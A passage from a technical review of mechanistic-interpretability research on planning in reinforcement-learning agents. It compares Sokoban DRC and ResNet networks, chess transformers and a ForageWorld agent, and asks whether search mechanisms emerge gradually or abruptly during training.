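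The larger DRC also generalized better to unfamiliar levels. With only 10,000 training levels, DRC(3,3)'s solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels, while DRC(1,1)'s was 33.5 points lower. With seven boxes instead of four, DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by 3.5% and DRC(1,1)'s by 18.5%. DRC(3,3) has only about 300,000 more parameters, so its additional computation may matter more than its size. Running the same tests on DRC(1,9) would help separate the effects of computation and size, because it has as many parameters as DRC(1,1).

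A simpler gated network, with no separate memory *c* and half the parameters in its recurrent layers, performed almost as well as the full DRC. This fits a later experiment on the fully trained DRC(3,3), in which Taufeeque and colleagues replaced parts of the network's state with their average values at the start of every move. Performance fell by 21% when they replaced *c*. The network solved no levels when they replaced the output *h*, so it mainly relies on *h* to carry information from one move to the next.

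### Whether a ResNet plans

A ResNet cannot use thinking steps, but it can still build a plan across its layers. Bush and colleagues conclude that theirs does, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that only one of their main findings, the plan representation, holds for their ResNet. The two networks and the tests differ considerably:

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
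| Blocks | 24, with two convolutions each | 9, with three convolutions each |
| Training steps | 250 million | 2 billion |
| Input | Symbolic board | Image |
| Main probe | One layer at a time | All layers together |
| Where box plans improve | Until about block 10 | Blocks 1 to 4 |
| Edits to the plan | Successful | None reported |

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Taufeeque and colleagues could not reproduce the findings that plans improve with thinking steps and that the agent paces, but a network without memory can't show either. Both studies agree that the plan improves from layer to layer. The first four blocks of Taufeeque and colleagues' network contain 12 convolutions with 4-by-4 filters. Each convolution moves information 1.5 squares on average, for a total of 18. The first ten blocks of the other network contain 20 convolutions, which can move information 20 squares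 if the filters are 3 by 3. Both plans may therefore form over a similar distance, though with only two networks this could be a coincidence.

Taufeeque and colleagues' probe has an F1 of 84.5% when it reads all layers of the ResNet, but only 63.9% on the best single layer. They suggest that different layers compute different parts of the plan, but the all-layer probe reads 1,024 activations per square and may assemble some of the plan itself. They describe the ResNet's plan as causal in their introduction, but their appendix reports no edits to it. Bush and colleagues' edits to their ResNet worked best in the first block, where they may have changed the network's representation of the board instead of its plan. Both ResNets represent future box movements, but the evidence that they use these representations is weaker than for the DRC.

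The ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has more than twice the parameters of DRC(3,3) and learns far more slowly. Pairing checkpoints with the same solve rate on unfiltered levels shows how much of the gap on medium levels is due to slower learning:

| Network | Training steps | Unfiltered levels solved | Medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% |
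| ResNet | 1 billion | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| DRC(3,3) | 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| ResNet | 2 billion | 97.9% | 59.4% |

At 95.4%, the ResNet does slightly better on medium levels, so the DRC's advantage at that stage is mostly that it learns faster. At 97.9%, the DRC leads by about seven points, perhaps because the remaining levels require longer plans. Each row describes a single network, and the two architectures differ in more than recurrence.

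### The DRC in Mini PacMan

Sokoban suits the DRC unusually well because each push changes only neighbouring squares and nothing moves unless the agent does. Bush and colleagues therefore also trained a DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps on Mini PacMan, in which an agent eats food in a 13-by-13 maze while ghosts chase it. Eating a power pill lets the agent eat the ghosts for 20 turns, and once it clears the maze, the food returns along with new ghosts.

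The researchers first looked for the agent's planned route using the label they had used in Sokoban, but found little evidence of it. After some experimentation, they found that probes could predict which squares the agent would step off within the next 16 moves. Probes that read a single square did this well, but they needed the neighbouring squares too to predict the direction of each step. The network may therefore spread information about direction across several squares, or it may represent only which squares the agent will visit.

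The decoded routes usually form connected paths and develop over several steps, as in Sokoban. Many end at a power pill or an edible ghost rather than covering the rest of the game. A short horizon makes sense because the agent crosses the same squares repeatedly and ghosts can force it to change course.

The results are preliminary. The researchers chose the 16-move label after another label failed, and they report no edits to test whether the agent uses these routes. They also examined the network only after training. The experiment suggests that a DRC can represent future movements in a second game, but that game is also played on a grid.

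### Size in chess networks

In a chess transformer, attention can connect any two squares in a single layer, so distant squares don't need extra layers to exchange information. Depth may still matter, because working out a reply and then a follow-up could take several layers in sequence.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained two smaller versions of their 270-million-parameter transformer. The finished networks performed as follows:

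| Parameters | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 2025 | 88.9% |
| 136 million | 2259 | 94.5% |
| 270 million | 2299 | 95.4% |

Increasing the network's size 15-fold cut the share of puzzles it failed from 11.1% to 5.5%, and roughly doubling the size again cut it to 4.6%. Larger networks may look further ahead or store more patterns, but the researchers did not test their internals for look-ahead. Factors other than size also affect strength. The smallest transformer narrowly outperformed AlphaZero's value network, which was rated 1992 and solved 82.0% of the puzzles, even though AlphaZero's networks have 27.6 million parameters.

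Jenner et al., Cruz, and Sandmann et al. all tested for look-ahead in the same 15-layer Leela design. No published study appears to have looked for it in a smaller Leela network. The puzzles were selected because a small network failed them, so a fair test of that network would need easier puzzles.

To separate the effects of depth and size, researchers could train a shallow, wide network and a deep, narrow one with the same number of parameters, then compare how many moves ahead patching has an effect. The deep network should look more moves ahead if look-ahead runs through the layers in sequence, but depth should matter less if look-ahead consists mostly of stored patterns.

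### Which conditions matter

Enough sequential computation to trace the route is the only requirement that follows directly from the design of these convolutional networks. A ResNet gets this computation from its depth, while a DRC can spread it over several moves. Thinking steps and pacing help only if the network has memory between moves, but forming a plan apparently doesn't require that memory, since both ResNets represent future box movements without it.

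Several ticks per move, several distinct layers and more parameters all seem to help, but nobody has found a minimum size. Even DRC(1,1), with fewer than a million parameters, represents short plans. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) measured solve rates at successive checkpoints and found that the benefit from thinking steps emerged during DRC(1,1)'s training much as it did in DRC(3,3). They did not repeat the probes at those checkpoints, so it is unknown whether smaller networks form plans later in training than larger ones.

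It is also unknown whether a network needs a grid-shaped hidden state to plan. The DRCs, the ResNets and Leela all keep separate activations for each square, which are an obvious place for a plan to form. The LSTM that Guez and colleagues tested has no such layout. It learned Sokoban poorly and gained nothing from thinking steps, but it may have failed because its design compressed the encoded board into 200 numbers before passing it to the memory, losing information about the position. The researchers also did not look for plans inside the LSTM.

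Bush and colleagues regard planning by a generic agent in a generic environment as an open question. They suggest probing a whole layer when no part of a network obviously corresponds to each part of the board. Researchers could start with an LSTM that receives the full encoded board, and test whether its activations predict distant pushes and whether editing them changes its moves. If the LSTM planned without a grid, the grid layout would be helpful but not necessary for planning. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the plan might exist in a form that the probes miss.

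## Gradual growth or abrupt appearance

Researchers who say an ability appeared abruptly can mean that the network's performance jumped from one checkpoint to the next, that the mechanism behind it formed quickly, or that early versions of the mechanism didn't help the network play. These don't always occur together. Weights that grow steadily can produce a sudden jump in solve rate, and a mechanism can form in a short burst even if every early version of it was useful.

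### How a score can create a jump

Suppose that solving a level requires *n* critical decisions, and that the network gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its solve rate is then

$$S = p^n$$

| Reliability per decision | 5 decisions | 20 decisions | 40 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 67% |

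When the network's per-decision reliability rises from 0.80 to 0.95, it goes from solving almost no 20-decision levels to solving more than a third. At 0.99, it solves 82%. The network has only become more consistent, but a researcher who saw only the solve rates might conclude that it had discovered something new. This apparent jump also comes later on longer levels. The network solves half of the 5-decision levels at a reliability of 0.87, but needs 0.98 to solve half of the 40-decision ones.

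Some abilities of language models seem to appear suddenly once the models reach a certain size. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) found that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scores, such as whether every digit of a sum is correct, and that scores with partial credit improved smoothly. They also produced artificial jumps in image networks by choosing harsh scores. They studied model size, but the same arithmetic applies to training time.

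Averaging can have the opposite effect, making abrupt learning look gradual. Sokoban levels need different numbers of decisions, so the network might learn to solve them at different times. Even if it learned each level abruptly, the overall solve rate would then rise smoothly. Averaging over several training runs blurs jumps in the same way.

The planning effect is a difference between two solve rates, so it inherits the first problem. Suppose that thinking steps always remove a tenth of the network's errors, from the start of training to the end. On levels with 20 decisions, the planning effect would still change a great deal:

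| Errors per decision | Solved without thinking | Solved with thinking | Planning effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.7 points |
| 5% | 35.8% | 39.8% | 4.0 points |
| 1% | 81.8% | 83.5% | 1.7 points |

The effect rises and then falls, although the network's ability to use extra computation never changes. Taufeeque and colleagues measured a curve of roughly this shape on medium levels. Their network may well have acquired the ability during the first 70 million steps, but the curve alone isn't enough to show it. Bush and colleagues measured a rise in plan accuracy between the first and fifteenth ticks. This problem affects their result less, because their score counts individual squares rather than whole levels.

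### Progress that the score misses

Performance can also stay flat while a mechanism grows. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the standard example in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, using 30% of all possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorized those pairs but failed on the rest for thousands of passes through the data. Then it rapidly learned to answer the unseen pairs too.

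The researchers worked out that the finished network adds by representing numbers as rotations at a few particular frequencies. They then tested how well the earlier checkpoints performed with only those frequencies, and how much worse they performed without them. The rotation method had developed steadily from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, while performance on unseen pairs barely changed. That performance jumped afterwards, when weight decay, a training pressure toward smaller weights, removed the memorized answers.

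The Sokoban network is unlikely to have a long delay of this kind. It trains on 900,000 levels, too many to memorize easily in 1.29 million parameters. Its training also uses almost no weight decay. Taufeeque and colleagues penalize only the output heads' weights, and so lightly that they believe the penalty has essentially no effect.

An early agent could also have a plan and still fail a level for other reasons. It may represent a good route but make the wrong pushes, or its last layers may override the route, as Leela's do in some puzzles. Researchers could test for this by erasing the path channels' stored values at each checkpoint, as Taufeeque and colleagues did in the finished network. If the erasure made an early agent choose worse pushes on levels that it failed anyway, the channels were improving its choices before they affected the solve rate.

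A second method would bypass the network's output layers. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with a much simpler readout, which combines next-move predictions from every square and was 77.9% accurate on medium levels. Researchers could fit such a readout to each checkpoint. If an early network played much better with the new readout than with its original output layers, that would suggest it was computing good moves before it could use them.

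### A shift in behaviour in ForageWorld

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) is one of the clearest reports of an abrupt change in a reward-trained agent, though it doesn't study any of the games covered so far. The researchers built ForageWorld, a survival game on a 96-by-96 grid, where the agent sees only the 9-by-11 area around it. The agent has to find cows and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Because cows run out in one place, it has to leave and come back. Its network has about 6.5 million parameters and a recurrent layer of 512 units.

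Early in training, the agents stayed near their starting point for long periods, a strategy the researchers call "fishing". Around iteration 20,000, several behaviours changed together. The agents travelled much further, both when exploring and when returning to known places. They balanced food against water better and made far more tools. Their defence against predators also began to improve, but gradually.

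The reward curves showed this change only partly. At each step, the agent receives

$$r = 0.1\left(1 + \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(x_i - 5)\right)$$

where the four values *x* are its health, food, drink and energy. An agent with all four above 5 earns 0.5, and one with only two above 5 still earns 0.1. (The paper's text describes the reward as positive only when all four are high, which doesn't match the formula.) An agent can therefore collect reward for a while without travelling, so a large change in how it lives need not cause an equally large change in reward. The published reward curves are also running averages over five agents, which would blur a jump in any one of them.

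It is hard to tell how abrupt the shift was, because Simmons-Edler and colleagues logged the agents only every 2,048 iterations, or about 134 million environment steps. A change that looks immediate on that schedule could have taken more than 65,000 weight updates. If researchers had logged the Sokoban network this rarely, most of its planning effect would have appeared between the first two records.

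Pruning is also a possible confound. The researchers removed 90% of the recurrent layer's weights during training to imitate the sparse connections in brains. Their settings give the pruning step as 20,000, which fits their description of it as mid-training if they counted in iterations. The agents' behaviour may therefore have changed just when the researchers pruned the network. Removing weights would more likely harm an agent than teach it to explore, and unpruned agents reached similar rewards. But the paper does not discuss the timing, and a timeline of the same behaviours in unpruned agents would show whether the change depended on pruning.

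Behaviour can also change without a change in planning. A linear decoder could predict the agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps ahead from the recurrent layer's activations, and its predictions improved later in training. However, the researchers had also trained these agents to report their own position, and without that objective the decoder did no better than chance. If an agent encodes its current position and moves in regular patterns, its activations could predict its future position even if it doesn't compare possible routes. The researchers did not edit the activations to test whether the agent uses this information.

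The paper describes the change as an abrupt shift in its main text, but says in an appendix on the agents' growing confidence in their moves that planning capacity emerges progressively. Both could be right, since the first description is about where the agents go and the second is about how decisively they choose. The task alone doesn't determine when the change happens, since agents that could see only in front of them began long-range exploration earlier in training.

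### The case for building search from useful parts

Gradient descent strengthens a weight only if doing so improves the training objective now, regardless of whether the weight will be useful later. So if search formed gradually, each stage probably helped in some way.

The Sokoban mechanism offers a plausible sequence of such stages. A box next to a target needs no route at all, only a signal to push. If the box is two squares away, extending a path by a single square is enough. The same extension kernel, applied repeatedly, then builds longer paths. Suppose each square passes on a fraction *a* of the signal it receives, and a signal must keep at least a fraction θ of its strength to affect a push. Ignoring the network's gates, a route can then reach

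$$L = \frac{\ln\theta}{\ln a} \text{ squares}$$

With θ at 0.04, the reach is about 3 squares when *a* is 0.3, 5 squares at 0.5, 9 at 0.7 and 14 at 0.8. Each increase brings more levels within reach, so training should keep strengthening the kernel. The reach also grows faster as *a* rises, so steady growth in this weight could look like an acceleration in planning.

Later parts can then build on earlier ones. Once routes run into walls, negative values at obstacles become useful, and the existing extension kernels can carry them back along a route. Competition becomes useful once two routes leave the same box, and long-term channels become useful once two planned pushes share a square. In five finished networks, the automatic method of Taufeeque and colleagues labelled between 26 and 33 short-term channels but only 2 to 5 long-term ones. This would fit long-term channels being added late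 to a mechanism that already worked, though counts from finished networks can't show the order in which the parts appeared.

Two other findings support this account. Guez and colleagues' DRC(3,3) solved 80% of unfiltered levels after 20 million training steps, and Taufeeque and colleagues report a compatible learning curve for theirs. Taufeeque and colleagues' network therefore probably solved most unfiltered levels when its winner-takes-all weights had only just acquired the right signs and were still weak. Strong competition between routes was evidently not necessary for good play, although the network may have solved many of those levels using rules of thumb.

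The other finding is that even short plans can be useful. The finished DRC(1,1), which is a different network and not an early checkpoint of DRC(3,3), makes only short plans. These plans improve during thinking steps, and the network then solves more levels.

### The case that the parts pay only together

The opposing argument relies on the strict definition of search, which requires a network to propose plans, evaluate them and select one. Without evaluation, the network can't rank its proposals and can only select one at random. Without proposals, it has nothing to evaluate. If this is right, a network gains no advantage in training from developing any one of these abilities first.

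A small calculation shows what this would look like. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the strengths of the three parts, and suppose that the network benefits only from their product, with an ideal value of 1. Gradient descent on the error ½(1 − *abc*)² changes *a* at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

and changes the other two likewise. If all three start at 0.01, each has almost nothing to gain from growing, because the other two are so weak. They take 90 units of time to reach 0.1, when the product is still only 0.001. In the next 10 units they reach 0.9 and the product passes 0.7. Performance stays flat for nine tenths of the time and then shoots up, even though every weight changes continuously.

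So parts that help only in combination can still form, as long as none starts at exactly zero. But the calculation predicts a long plateau, and the Sokoban network's rapid early progress shows little sign of one. Planning could still have plateaued while the network's heuristics improved. That would fit Bush and colleagues' view that thinking steps help only once plans are well enough formed.

The argument's weakest assumption is that the parts have no other use. A network that chooses moves needs some form of selection whether or not it plans. Representations of routes may also have helped the value head before they influenced any moves. In that case, each part would have been useful on its own before the parts worked together.

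The argument is stronger for abilities beyond routing a single box. Comparing two complete solutions might be useless until the network can follow both accurately. Researchers know of no mechanism for this comparison in the Sokoban network, so they can't yet look for its early forms. Incomplete lookahead may also do more harm in chess than in Sokoban. A chess network that foresees its own capture of a piece but not the opponent's recapture could play worse than one that relies on a sensible rule of thumb.

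Removing one part at a time at successive checkpoints would help distinguish these accounts. If search grew from pieces that were already useful, removing path extension should harm play even at checkpoints where competition has not yet formed. If the parts help only in combination, removing any one of them should make little difference at first, but later should harm play about as much as removing all three. Evidence that extension and competition formed at different times would also favour the first account.

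### Dates from different training runs

The table lists the events that researchers have dated. For the Sokoban and ForageWorld agents, the number of weight updates is calculated from the training settings, assuming that Taufeeque and colleagues made one update per 5,120 environment steps, as their description implies.

| Network | Event | Environment steps | Share of run | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
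| DRC(3,3), Taufeeque and colleagues | Winner-takes-all weights acquire the right signs | 10–19 million | 0.5–0.9% | 2,000–3,700 |
| The same network | Most of the planning effect has appeared | 70 million | 3.5% | 13,700 |
| The same network | The planning effect stops growing | 200 million | 10% | 39,000 |
| DRC(3,3), Bush and colleagues | Plans become readable and thinking steps become useful | Within 50 million | Within 20% | Within 156,000 |
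| AlphaZero | Standard openings replace a nearly uniform choice | Not given | 2.5–6% | 25,000–60,000 |
| AlphaZero | King safety, threats and mobility become important | Not given | 3.2% | 32,000 |
| Hex agent | Search, then the policy network, improves on concept tests | Not given | About 50% | Not given |
| ForageWorld agents | Long-distance foraging replaces waiting | 1.31 billion | 44% | 640,000 |

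The two Sokoban runs are hard to compare by training steps because their networks were updated at different rates. Bush and colleagues updated theirs every 320 steps, and Taufeeque and colleagues every 5,120. After 50 million steps, the first network had received about 156,000 updates and the second fewer than 10,000. The second would need 800 million steps to receive as many. Comparing the runs by updates is also imperfect, because an update based on 5,120 steps gives a more accurate estimate of the best direction in which to change the weights than one based on 320.

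The share of a run is even less informative, because researchers choose when to stop. Seventy million steps are 3.5% of one Sokoban run and would be 28% of the other. Run length also affects learning, because both teams lowered the learning rate steadily over the run from the same starting value. At 50 million steps, the rate had fallen by 20% in Bush and colleagues' run and by about 2.5% in the longer one, so a similar slowdown in progress could have different causes.

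The networks also learned from different experience at each training step. Bush and colleagues gave their agent a symbolic board and a step penalty a tenth as large, and relied less on the network's own value estimates when assigning credit for later rewards. The ForageWorld agents trained on each batch of experience four times. AlphaZero learned from targets that contained the results of a search, and the count of updates does not include the computation used for that search.

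Comparing networks at equal solve rates avoids some of these problems, provided that they play the same game. Comparing the order of events within a single run is safer still, because training time is measured the same way for all of them, but it would require taking every measurement on the same checkpoints. The run whose weights have been analysed at known points in training has no published probe scores from early in training, and no weight analysis has been published for the run that does have early scores.
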